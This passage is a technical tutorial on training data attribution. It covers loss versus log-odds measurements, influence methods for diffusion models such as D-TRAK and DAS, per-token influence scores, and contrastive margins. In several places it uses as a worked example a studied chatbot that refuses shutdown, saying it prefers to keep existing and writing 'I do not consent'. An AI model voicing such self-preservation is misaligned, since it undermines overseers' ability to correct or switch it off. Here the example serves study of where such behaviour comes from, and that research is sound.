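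When researchers average f over several models per subset, as they usually do to reduce noise, the choice of scale can change which subset ranks higher. Suppose two models trained on one subset both give p = 0.9, and two trained on another give 0.7 and 0.999. The first subset has the higher average probability, 0.9 against 0.85, and the lower average loss. The second has the higher average log-odds, 3.9 against 2.2. Wang and colleagues average 50 models per subset for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 100 for the regression tasks, so their choice of scale could affect their results in this way.

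### Changing the scale for the training examples

Yu and colleagues ran an ablation that isolates the effect of the scale on the training side. They measured the query in log-odds throughout and changed only the function whose gradient represents each training document, from the usual cross-entropy loss to the negative log-odds of each token. Because a document contains many tokens, this switch changes how much each token counts.

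In one setting, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 50 invented functions, each of which always returns the same value. Fifty documents described each function. The training data also contained 2,500 distractors, single lines that copied the wording of the test queries but were about other functions. They measured the share of a function's 50 documents that a method ranked in its top 50. For the plain gradient dot product, this share was 0.01 with the loss, no better than chance, and 0.35 with log-odds. Scoring each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share to 0.30 with the loss and 1.00 with log-odds.

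The model had learned these documents well, so it often gave a probability p close to 1 to the tokens that stated the fact. The loss gives such a token a weight of 1−p, which is close to zero, so less relevant tokens dominate the document's score. For another query, about an invented rule for sorting objects, switching to log-odds moved one of the correct documents from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12.

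Recovering the right documents doesn't prove that removing them would change the model, so Yu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked documents from FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark for tracing facts to training text, and retrained. At the largest removal size, accuracy fell by 8% with standard TRAK and by 40% when they dropped its 1 − pᵢ factor so that the training examples were measured in log-odds. Using log-odds also produced a larger drop for EK-FAC and the dot product at every removal size they tried.

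This is surprising because the model was trained on cross-entropy loss and the influence formula calls for the gradient of that loss. Missing curvature information may explain it. In logistic regression, each example contributes to the Hessian in proportion to p(1−p). If no other example shares an example's direction in parameter space, the inverse Hessian divides its gradient by p(1−p). This cancels the 1−p in the loss gradient and leaves a factor of 1/p, which is close to 1 for a confident example, as it would be with log-odds. The plain dot product has no curvature term, so the 1−p remains. TRAK also keeps the 1−p but leaves out the p(1−p) weights, because Park and colleagues found that they had little effect in their experiments. Switching to log-odds may therefore compensate for how these methods approximate curvature, in which case the gain should shrink as the curvature estimates improve.

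## When a substitute measurement predicts better

An attribution method can predict changes in one quantity better when it uses the gradient of a different quantity. Diffusion models, which generate images, are a clear example. For these models, it helps to separate two roles that f has played so far. The target is the quantity whose change we want to predict, and the LDS test measures it in retrained models. The estimator function is the function whose gradient enters the attribution formula.

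Training a diffusion model means adding random noise ε to an image x, at one of perhaps 1,000 strengths called timesteps, and teaching a network to predict ε from the noisy image x_t. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts its noise estimate step by step, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. The usual training loss, known as the simple loss, is the squared error of the prediction ε_θ, averaged over timesteps and draws of noise:

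L_simple(x) = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Someone who asks whether certain copyrighted works made an image likelier would naturally choose the log-probability of generating that image as the target. This is hard to compute, because many denoising paths can end in the same image. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, go through the alternatives:

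- The simple loss on the image is easy to compute, but its link to the probability is loose.
- The variational bound is a lower limit on the log-probability. It uses the same squared errors as the simple loss but weights the timesteps differently.
- The probability of the one path that produced the image ignores all the other paths, and it changes if someone merely rescales the intermediate images.
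- An exact calculation of the marginal log-probability exists, but it describes the model only when sampling is deterministic, and its gradient is hard to obtain.

### D-TRAK

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Their target was always the simple loss. The obvious way to apply TRAK is to build its gradients from the simple loss too, but they found by chance that several other functions worked better. One was the squared norm of the predicted noise, E‖ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², which leaves out the true noise altogether. They called the resulting method D-TRAK. With 1,000 timesteps, the LDS in percent was:

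| Function supplying the gradients | Held-out images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loss, the same as the target | 22.4 | 15.5 |
| Variational bound | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| Squared norm of the predicted noise | 32.4 | 23.9 |
| Average value of the predicted noise | 30.4 | 21.5 |

The strangest result is in the last row. The average value of the predicted noise doesn't measure how well the model fits an image, yet its gradient predicted changes in the loss better than the loss's own gradient did.

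D-TRAK also outperformed TRAK on a test that did not use the LDS. Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images that each method scored highest, retrained the model, and generated images again from the same random seeds. The median distance between old and new images was 8.97 for D-TRAK and 5.90 for TRAK.

The squared norm isn't necessarily the better measurement of an image, because D-TRAK changes the function on the training side of TRAK as well as in the query gradient. Zheng and colleagues say they have no satisfactory theoretical explanation for D-TRAK's better predictions, but they point to a precedent in classifiers, where Park and colleagues found that TRAK predicted the loss better with log-odds gradients than with loss gradients.

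### Changing only the query gradient

Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment, changing only the query gradient and keeping the training gradients and the curvature matrix tied to the loss the model was trained on. They used K-FAC for the curvature matrix, which is EK-FAC without refitted eigenvalues.

Their method, with the simple loss as both target and estimator function, had a higher LDS than D-TRAK in every setting they tried. Like the switch to log-odds in language models, D-TRAK may be compensating for a poor curvature estimate. Replacing the loss with the squared norm changes the curvature matrix in TRAK, but it would not change theirs, because the true noise ε doesn't appear in their matrix.

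Even with better curvature, the gradient of the simple loss predicted changes in the variational bound better than the bound's own gradient did. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also report that their proxies predict the marginal log-probability well.

To find out why, they split the loss by timestep and tried to predict each part using the gradient of each of the others. The gradient at a noisier timestep generally predicted the loss at a less noisy one well, and sometimes much better than the less noisy timestep's own gradient did. This helps to explain the result for the bound. Under the formula and noise schedule in Zheng and colleagues' paper, with a common choice of variance, the bound weights the first of 1,000 timesteps about 90 times as heavily as the 500th. The simple loss weights them equally, so its gradient depends much less on the timesteps that influence functions handle badly.

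The substitution is fragile, however. Influence functions approximate the effect of small changes in weight, so they should work better when the selected examples lose half their weight than when they are removed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained models that way and found that the noisier timesteps still gave the stronger correlations, but with the opposite sign. The losses at different timesteps were negatively correlated in the retrained models themselves. For the first 200 or so timesteps, the correct estimator function failed completely. Someone who chose a substitute by testing it on data removal, then used it to decide which data to down-weight, could get the ranking backwards.

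Removing half of the training data almost always raised the loss on a generated image. On CIFAR-2, the losses at timesteps 1, 50 and 100 rose in every case plotted. But influence functions predicted rises and falls about equally often, and they overestimated the size of the changes. Both errors can leave the LDS unchanged, because it compares only ranks.

For a given generated image, the variational bound stayed nearly constant whichever half of the training data was missing, and two images extremely rarely swapped places in likelihood from one model to another. Once the training sets were large enough, models trained on separate sets also gave nearly identical exact log-probabilities. Mlodozeniec and colleagues doubt that the true chance of generating an image is so insensitive to the data, and suspect the bound is a poor proxy. But they also found, as earlier work had, that models trained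 on large enough separate sets generate nearly identical images from the same seed. Perhaps no particular half of a large dataset matters much, because the other half can replace it. Either way, a method with a respectable LDS on the bound may only have ranked very small differences.

The rankings were still useful for finding influential images. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed the top-ranked 2% or 10% of training images and retrained the model, the loss on the generated images rose more than when they removed the images that competing methods ranked highest.

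### Can a loss hide a change in the output?

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffusion Attribution Score* that the problem is the loss itself, because it measures how far the prediction is from the true noise, and two quite different predictions can be equally far away. Suppose the true noise is (1, 1), the original model predicts (1, 0) and a retrained model predicts (0, 1). Both models have a squared error of 1 and a squared norm of 1, so neither the simple loss nor D-TRAK's substitute changes, even though the squared distance between the two predictions is 2.

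Their method, the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS), estimates this distance directly:

DAS(i) ≈ E‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_θ₋ᵢ(x_t, t)‖²

where θ₋ᵢ are the parameters after retraining without example i. It approximates the new parameters with one step of Newton's method and the new prediction with a straight line, so it needs no retraining.

To support the argument, Lin and colleagues generated 60 images, retrained the model without 1,000 random training images, and generated the 60 again from the same seeds. The distance between old and new images had a correlation of 0.257 with the change in loss and 0.485 with the change in predicted noise. This is the right kind of test because it compares each measurement with what a viewer would see. However, with only 60 images, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.1. Predicted noise should also have some advantage because the model uses it to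 build the images. Even so, the change in predicted noise accounts for less than a quarter of the variance in image distance.

DAS also scored 43.1% on the LDS for held-out CIFAR-2 images with 100 timesteps, compared with 33.7% for D-TRAK, but the target in that test was still the simple loss. Lin and colleagues defend this by writing the change in loss as the squared distance between the predictions plus a cross term, which they say is zero for an ideal noise predictor. But if the cross term is zero, the change in loss equals the change in output, which undercuts their complaint that the loss can hide changes in output. (In the example above, the cross term is −2.) They also treat the retrained model as the ideal one, which would mean that removing data lowers the loss, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues almost always saw it rise. And the cross term is guaranteed to be zero only on average over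 the whole data distribution, not for a single image.

DAS may succeed on the loss for a simpler reason. Its scores are squares, so they can't show whether an example pushed the loss up or down. The missing sign matters little if nearly every removal pushes the loss the same way, but it could matter more for other targets. If one training example shifts a prediction by 1 and another by −1, removing both changes nothing to first order, but their DAS scores add up to 2.

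DAS also differs from D-TRAK in more than its measurement. In its derivation, the training side is the true gradient of the simple loss, and the curvature matrix comes from the model's outputs, much as in Mlodozeniec and colleagues' method. Either change could account for part of the gain.

As for D-TRAK, Lin and colleagues think that the squared norm works because it removes the true noise from the comparison. An experiment in Zheng and colleagues' paper counts against this. The two gradients are

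∇L_simple = E[2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀ∇ε_θ] and ∇L_square = E[2ε_θᵀ∇ε_θ]

Zheng and colleagues replaced the factor in front of ∇ε_θ with ηε_θ − (1−η)ε and varied η from 0 to 1. The LDS was lowest at η = 0.5, which corresponds to the simple loss. It rose towards both ends, including η = 0, where only the true noise remains in the factor. At both ends, the factor no longer shrinks when the prediction is accurate, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that this preserves more of the information in ∇ε_θ. A language model's loss has the same problem as the simple loss, because its gradient shrinks on confident tokens.

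### Later explanations and reruns

*Concept-TRAK* (2025) offers another explanation: random noise enters the simple loss both directly and through x_t, so its gradient is unreliable unless averaged over many draws. If this were the only cause, the gap should close as the number of timesteps grows. On held-out CIFAR-2 images, raising the number of timesteps from 10 to 1,000 cut D-TRAK's lead over TRAK from 14 points to 10, so noisy gradients probably explain some of it. On ArtBench-2, a set of paintings in two styles, TRAK roughly matched D-TRAK when Zheng and colleagues used 1,000 timesteps and the best checkpoint instead of the last one.

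Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, ran all three methods again as baselines for their own. Here are their LDS values for generated images, in percent, next to those Lin and colleagues report for 100 timesteps:

| | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, Lin and colleagues | 15.9 | 25.7 | 30.7 |
| CIFAR-2, Li and colleagues | 8.5 | 10.2 | 12.7 |
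| ArtBench-2, Lin and colleagues | 20.0 | 26.5 | 32.3 |
| ArtBench-2, Li and colleagues | 18.4 | 22.7 | 30.5 |
| SB-Pokemon, Li and colleagues | 10.7 | 33.9 | 33.6 |

The methods mostly keep their ranking, but the size of the gain changes, and a substitute that helps a great deal on one dataset may hardly help on another. D-TRAK's lead over TRAK shrinks from 10 points to less than 2 on CIFAR-2, but it is 23 points on SB-Pokemon, a synthetic set of Pokémon pictures, where DAS adds nothing.

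Some of what these scores capture may not depend on the model's gradients. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares patches of the generated image with patches of the training images, without using the model, and performs nearly as well as the gradient-based methods. Like BM25 for text, this method returns the same ranking whatever the target.

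### Reporting the target and the estimator function

These studies are easier to compare if one writes out which function fills each role:

| | Target | Query gradient | Training gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | simple loss | simple loss | simple loss |
| D-TRAK | simple loss | squared norm | squared norm |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues, with a substitute | variational bound | simple loss | simple loss |
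| DAS | simple loss | predicted noise | simple loss |

When a paper reports only "the measurement function", readers have to guess which column the term refers to. Mlodozeniec and colleagues label all three in their ablations, and the formula in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) has separate symbols for the query gradient and the training gradient.

The question should determine the target, even if that target works poorly as the measurement function in the estimator. In a copyright dispute, the target might be how much the generated image changes when the model is retrained without the disputed works. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) addresses this kind of target more directly, by computing the effect of training examples on generated samples without first estimating a change in the network's weights.

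The estimator function is then an engineering choice, judged by how well it predicts the target in retrained models. The retraining should test the same kind of change the analyst has in mind, given what happened when Mlodozeniec and colleagues halved the weights. It is also safer to choose the function on one set of queries and report its LDS on another, because trying enough functions will turn up one that looks good by luck. A substitute's scores are best read as a ranking, because a score of 0.3 computed from the squared norm does not predict a change of 0.3 in the loss, and its sign may also be wrong.

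Some applications need more than one substitution. *CUPID* (2025) selects training data for robots whose control policy is a diffusion model. Its target is the robot's performance, which it links to the log-probabilities of the robot's actions. Those are as hard to compute as the log-probability of an image, so it replaces them with the denoising loss or the squared norm. If the selected data fail to improve the robot, either the link between actions and performance or the substitute for the log-probability could be at fault, and checking the scores against the denoising loss alone would not show which.

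## Measuring a generated sequence and its individual tokens

The usual measurement for a generated answer, and the one that Grosse and colleagues use for the chatbot's refusal to be shut down, is the log-probability of the completion y given the prompt x:

f(θ) = log p(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The prompt provides context but adds no terms to the measurement. Each token's probability is conditioned on the actual earlier tokens in the completion, even where the model would more often have generated different ones.

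Influence is linear in f, so a training document's score on the completion is the sum of its scores on the tokens. Writing f_t for the term that belongs to token t,

I(z; f) = Σ_t I(z; f_t)

Suppose that a completion has four tokens, the third of which states the fact that interests the analyst. Two invented documents have these scores:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (the fact) | Token 4 | Sum |
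|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Document B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

B ranks first on the whole completion, but A ranks first on the fact. This can happen if B is written in the same style as the answer, which makes every word a little likelier, and A states the fact in a very different style. The sum is right to rank B first, because B does more to make this exact text likely, but the analyst can't use it to find where the model learned the fact.

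### Surprising tokens dominate the sum

Because of the weight 1−p, tokens that the model predicts confidently add little to a document's score, as in a sum of losses over queries. If the model gave the opening word of its answer a probability of 0.3 and the key name a probability of 0.99, a document that raises the log-odds of both by the same amount gets 70 times as much credit for the opening word.

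Reinforcement learning adjusts the log-probabilities of tokens that the model has generated, and research on it offers some measurements of this effect. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove that the norm of one token's gradient with respect to any layer's output lies between two multiples of 1−p, where p is the token's probability. The multiples depend on the network and may be far apart. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, the norm of the gradient over all the parameters was roughly proportional to 1−p. Updating the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of high-probability tokens more than updating on the high-probability tokens themselves did.

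*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with a probability below 0.2 gave a gradient about four times as long as the full gradient, while tokens above 0.8 gave one half as long. (A part can be longer than the whole if the gradients of different tokens partly cancel, or if each group's gradient is an average over that group alone.)

The sum over a long answer therefore mostly reflects the points where the text could easily have gone another way. Some of these matter a great deal, such as the word that commits a chatbot to refusing, while others matter little, such as a choice between "The" and "It". Surprising tokens are useful at least in reinforcement learning, where *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that leaving them out of training made the model's reasoning worse.

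Adding up log-odds instead of log-probabilities divides each token's score by 1−p. If token 3 in the example had a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.5, the totals would become 8.8 for A and 4.0 for B, so A would rank first. But this also boosts every other high-probability token, including the second half of a word when the first half makes it predictable.

### Length, information and spans

Dividing f by the number of tokens gives a mean per token. For a single completion, this doesn't change the ranking. In the example, B still ranks above A, with 0.25 against 0.2. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) divides by the completion's information content, −log p(y | x), to compare completions of different lengths. This also leaves the ranking for a single completion unchanged. The information content is in nats because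 the logarithm is to base e.

The choice matters once an analyst compares or averages scores across completions. Suppose a document raises the log-probability of two completions by 2 each:

| | Short, surprising completion | Long, predictable completion |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 50 |
| Information in nats | 40 | 10 |
| Score on the sum | 2 | 2 |
| Score per token | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Score per nat | 0.05 | 0.2 |

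The sum gives the same effect for each completion, the mean makes the effect on the short one look larger, and dividing by nats makes the effect on the predictable one look larger.

With the sum, long completions tend to dominate an average over completions because they have more terms. The mean over tokens avoids this but is sensitive to padding. A polite, predictable preamble adds tokens but hardly changes the gradient of the sum, so the same answer seems less influenced when it follows a long preamble. Dividing the sum by nats instead of tokens is less sensitive to padding, since predictable tokens carry little information.

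Dividing the score by the completion's information content in nats also makes up for the small gradients of confident completions. For a one-token answer, the score per nat equals the score on log-odds times (1−p)/(−log p). This factor is 0.995 at p = 0.99, 0.72 at p = 0.5 and 0.21 at p = 0.01, so confident answers keep nearly all their log-odds score. In a longer completion, however, the surprising tokens still dominate, because the division applies the same divisor to every token. For a nearly certain completion, both the score and the information content are close to zero, and rounding errors can swamp the ratio. The analyst must also hold the information content fixed when taking the gradient. Otherwise f is log p divided by −log p, which is always −1, so its gradient is zero.

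Masking moves A above B, which none of these divisions would do. It keeps only the terms for a chosen span of the completion, in this case token 3. The model still receives the rest of the completion as context.

That context can be a problem because it may already determine what the model writes in the span. In the refusal that Grosse and colleagues studied, the chatbot writes that it would prefer to continue existing before it writes, in a later sentence, "I do not consent". By then, the word "not" may be close to certain. A mask that selects only that word would then measure how the model completes a refusal it has already begun, and would miss most of what made it refuse. Starting the span earlier would include the tokens where the refusal is decided, but also many that reflect its wording.

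An analyst can also put off the decision by treating every token as a separate query, then adding up the scores for any span later without searching the training data again. This requires one query gradient per token, which is manageable for short completions. Grosse and colleagues compress the query vectors to rank 32, which lets hundreds of queries fit in memory for a single pass over the training data, with negligible error in the scores. That pass takes most of the compute. They note that computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which they put in the millions of dollars.

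Measuring each token separately would produce 60 ranked lists of documents for a 60-token answer. Many would be for commas and words like "of", and an analyst who searches all the lists for a striking document will probably find one. It is safer to choose the tokens of interest before looking at the results.

### Splitting the query or the training document

The training document is a sequence of tokens as well, and its loss is also a sum. Splitting both sides gives a table with one score for each pair of tokens. Here is an invented one for document A, which in this version has only three tokens:

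| | Query token 1 | Query token 2 | Query token 3 | Query token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training token 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training token 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Training token 3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The bottom row gives the whole document's effect on each query token. The last column gives each training token's effect on the whole completion, which is what papers usually show when they colour a training document by influence. Such a heatmap would highlight training token 2 but would not show that it affects the fact and not the wording. "Per-token influence" can mean the bottom row, the last column or the individual cells, so readers have to check which a paper computes.

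Dividing by the length of each training document can change how the documents rank for a query, while dividing by the length of the completion never does. Suppose a 50-token document has one token that scores 0.5, a 500-token document has one that scores 1, and all their other tokens score zero. The longer document ranks first by sum (1 versus 0.5), but the shorter one ranks first by mean (0.01 versus 0.002).

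Yu and colleagues average over the document and argue that this dilutes the few tokens that carry the evidence. In their test with invented functions, they raised the number of documents about each function from 1 to 50 and measured the share of the right documents each method recovered. TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Combining log-odds gradients with top-token scoring raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. An average of the top tokens worked very well as a search score in this test, but it no longer estimates the effect of removing the document, because it ignores tokens with the opposite influence.

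### A training token as target and as input

A document's gradient is a sum of contributions from each position in the text. In their simpler method for splitting a document's score, Grosse and colleagues multiply each contribution by H⁻¹∇f, layer by layer, and the results add up to the full score.

These numbers are easy to misread. A position's contribution depends on both earlier tokens, which shape the network's internal values at that position, and later tokens, whose losses send gradients back through it. If the network collects information about a sentence at its full stop, the heatmap may highlight the full stop even though deleting it would change little. The highlighting also falls one token early. When a passage is influential because the model learned to predict "George", the heatmap highlights the word before it, "President". Grosse and colleagues learned little from the sign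 of a single token's score, and recommend using the heatmaps to find the relevant part of a document.

In an appendix, they ask more directly how the trained parameters would change if one erased a single training token. The answer depends on which role of the token one erases, because in language-model training every token is both a target that the model learns to predict and part of the input from which it predicts later tokens.

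To erase a token as a target, one drops its term from the document's loss and leaves the text alone. Computing a separate gradient for each token would be slow, so Grosse and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Compute v = H⁻¹∇f, the direction in parameter space that belongs to the query.
2. Move the parameters a small step α in that direction, to θ′ = θ + αv.
3. Run the training document through the model with the parameters θ and again with θ′.
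4. For each training token, subtract the log-probability under θ from the log-probability under θ′, and divide by α.

The result approximates the score the token would get if it were the target, because a small step changes a log-probability by the step times the gradient. The same two runs give scores for all the tokens, and these scores add up to the document's score. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a related method, but its heatmaps plot the absolute difference between a token's log-likelihoods under updated models, so they don't show the direction of the effect.

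Erasing a token as an input is less natural, since text with a missing token is no longer ordinary text. Grosse and colleagues say they found no satisfying way to define it, so they settled for shrinking to zero the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input. The token's score is how much the document's influence changes when the embedding's size changes slightly. The same shortcut works, but it needs a gradient calculation at θ and another at θ′ instead of two plain runs. These scores need not add up to the document's score.

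They show the benefit of this with the prompt "Water is composed of" and the completion "hydrogen and oxygen". The most influential training passage discusses hydrogen cars and contains almost the same sentence. Of its tokens, "water" scores highest as an input and "hydrogen" scores highest as a target, as expected if the passage taught the model to predict "hydrogen" after "water". This is only one example, but it fits a broader result in the same paper. Training texts had a substantial influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. A text that mentions hydrogen first and water afterwards trains the model to predict "water", but the measurement is the probability of "hydrogen".

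### Token influence from covariances

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* estimates the influence of every training token on every query token without a Hessian. The method starts at the trained parameters and takes many small, noisy training steps, with a penalty for drifting far from the start. At each step it records the loss on every training token and every query token. If the losses on a training token and a query token tend to rise and fall together, extra weight on the training token should lower the loss on the query token.

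In the paper's notation, the influence of token s in training text i on token s′ in query j is

BIF = −Cov(ℓ_{i,s}(w), ℓ_{j,s′}(w))

where w stands for the sampled parameters and ℓ for the loss on a token. With log-probability as the measurement instead of the loss, the minus sign disappears. For models with a well-behaved minimum, the leading term of this covariance is the ordinary influence function.

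Covariances are additive, so summing them over all token pairs gives the influence of the whole document on the whole completion. For its heatmaps, the paper instead uses correlations, which divide each covariance by the standard deviations of the two tokens' losses. This keeps tokens with highly variable losses from dominating and should make confidently predicted tokens more visible, since their losses presumably vary little. But correlations aren't additive, so the cells of a heatmap can't be summed to give a document's score.

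In the open model Pythia-2.8B, the strongest correlations link tokens with related meanings, such as "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". Totals over a whole completion look much less meaningful. The paper ranks 400 training sequences by their influence on an answer from a query by Grosse and colleagues, in which a chatbot says its objective is to help people. The top sequences mostly share tokens with that answer. Full stops correlate strongly with full stops, "service" with "services" and "serving", and "my" with "myself". In one sequence, "for" and "to" account for most of the score.

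Many small matches can thus put a document at the top even if it is unrelated to the answer's point, like document B in the four-token example. The paper suggests that the model's size and the small pool of 400 sequences contributed to this result, and EK-FAC's top sequences for the same query were no easier to interpret. Grosse and colleagues had also found that token overlap matters most in small models, so the result may be weak evidence about large ones.

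The retraining evidence is weaker for language than for images. When the researchers fine-tuned a model with 14 million parameters on Wikipedia text, the covariance method had an LDS of 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for plain gradient similarity. They blame the low score on the difficulty of sampling parameters well. Computing the document scores from average losses per document gave the same LDS as averaging over the table of token pairs. This match follows from the algebra of covariances and doesn't show that the individual cells are right, since the test checks only the totals.

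Which method is faster depends on the job. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries on Pythia-2.8B, the covariance method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, which first has to fit its curvature matrices and store 41 GiB of results. On a small image classifier, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the covariance method. EK-FAC also compares better as the number of queries grows, because it fits the matrices only once.

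The paper calls token-by-token scores impractical for classical methods, which would need a separate scoring pass for every token. Grosse and colleagues' shortcut makes this doubtful for a single completion. With one shifted copy of the parameters per query token, a 60-token completion would take 61 runs over the training text. The covariance method used 2,000 samples in the speed test, and each sample needs its own run. By this count, the covariance method needs fewer runs only above about 2,000 query tokens, although the count leaves out the time to fit the curvature. Neither paper reports timings for this comparison.

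### Influence between classes of tokens

A measurement can also cover a whole class of tokens, such as every closing bracket in a set of texts. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used the covariance method to study such classes in Pythia-14M at many points during training. They sorted tokens into six overlapping classes: opening delimiters such as "(", closing delimiters, formatting such as line breaks, beginnings or middles of words, ends of words, and induction patterns. A token belongs to an induction pattern if it and the token before it have already occurred together earlier in the text. For instance, once "Harry Potter" has appeared, the model can predict "Potter" after the next "Harry".

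They averaged the correlations between each pair of classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens because overlap alone could have produced high values. The per-token losses require no computation beyond the sampling. But the table can get large, since 600 sequences of 55 tokens, the size they list for these experiments, have about 1.1 billion token pairs.

Tokens of the same class generally influenced one another strongly. To check this, Lee and colleagues predicted each token's class from the 30 tokens that most influenced it. By the end of training, the predictions were more accurate than chance for all six classes.

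The relations between classes changed during training, sometimes in sign. Very early on, extra weight on opening delimiters helped the model predict closing ones, and the reverse. Soon, as the model learned to tell the two classes apart, extra weight on either made its predictions of the other worse. Later in training, however, extra weight on opening curly brackets could improve predictions of closing ones, and the reverse. The same was true of square and angle brackets, but not of parentheses. An average over all delimiters hides that difference, as does the log-probability of a piece of code that contains both opening and closing brackets, where effects of opposite sign can cancel.

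Influence between induction tokens began to grow after only 128 training steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then declined. Lee and colleagues then trained their own copy of the model and measured influence between sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply just after the model began to form induction heads, the components that do this kind of copying, while influence between the unrepeated halves stayed low. No two sequences shared tokens, so overlap can't explain the result.

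They then tested whether the timing mattered in a transformer with 3 million parameters. They multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 steps at different points in training. Doing so near the start delayed the formation of induction heads or prevented it. Starting at step 2,000 made little difference, and starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 sped it up, in line with the influence measured in an unmodified run. All the runs began from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order. This isolates the effect of timing but doesn't show how much the critical window would shift between random starts.

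## Comparing a completion with an alternative

A document can rank first on a whole completion merely because it shares the completion's style. Masking helps only if the analyst knows which tokens matter. Another approach is to name a second completion and measure how strongly the model favours one over the other:

f = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

A contrastive measurement is the margin f = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x), where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred completion and y⁻ is the dispreferred one. Its query gradient is ∇log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | x). Because influence is linear in f, a document's score is its score on y⁺ minus its score on y⁻.

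Subtracting one completion's gradient from the other's removes whatever contributes equally to both. For example, "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" have identical terms for "The boy hurt", which cancel exactly. At the next position, each log-probability is a logit minus the same normalising term, which also cancels. If each pronoun is one token, only the difference between the two logits remains. Any later tokens follow different words, so their gradients cancel only approximately.

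Two paragraphs that differ from the first word have no identical terms. But a document on their common topic, or in their common format, will often raise both log-probabilities by similar amounts. Here are some invented scores for the chatbot that refuses to be shut down:

| | Refusal | Consent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article about switching off computers | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Transcript of polite assistant replies | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
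| Story in which a robot begs to stay on | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

The story ranks last on the refusal alone and first on the difference. The first column is better for finding out why the chatbot wrote fluently about shutdown at all, because taking the difference removes that information. Keeping both columns also helps, because a training example can produce a difference of 1 by making the refusal more likely or by making consent less likely.

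### Tracing invented facts in summaries

In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto used this difference to find the training data that caused a summariser to hallucinate. They planted errors by making four name swaps, such as "England" to "China" and "London" to "Belfast", in some news summaries, and left the articles unchanged. Each swap affected between 0.35% and 1.2% of the training data. For each swap, they took five generated summaries that repeated the error, restored the original name to make the alternative, and ranked the training examples.

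The method that compared the wrong summary with an alternative averaged 93 on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking. BM25 averaged 13, and TracIn, which used only the wrong summary, averaged 3.

The method differs from TracIn in more than its use of a contrast. It trains the model for a few steps on the corrected summaries and separately on the wrong ones, then compares each training example's loss under the two resulting models. It also trains a classifier on the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring examples. On the London–Belfast swap, the full method scored 96, compared with 86 without the classifier and 18 without the contrast. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2 to 87. The contrast therefore seems to account for most of the gain, at least for planted errors where changing one name gives a perfect alternative.

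The method also worked on real errors. Ladhak and colleagues corrected 20 summaries of New York Times articles that named people the articles didn't mention. After they removed the method's top 50,000 training examples and retrained, the rate of such errors fell from 18.1% to 5.2%. Removing TracIn's top 50,000 instead left it at 17.9%. This comparison changes every part of the method at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast.

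### The logistic form

With many pairs, one can average the margins, or first pass each margin m through the logistic loss:

ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

If the model had to choose between the two completions in proportion to their probabilities, it would choose y⁺ with probability σ(m). The logistic loss is therefore the ordinary loss on a two-way choice, and the margin is the log-odds of that choice. As with single answers, switching from log-odds to loss changes how much each pair counts in an average:

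∇ℓ = −σ(−m) ∇m

| Margin | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|
| −5 (clearly wrong) | 0.993 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.5 |
| 1 (narrowly right) | 0.27 |
| 5 (clearly right) | 0.007 |

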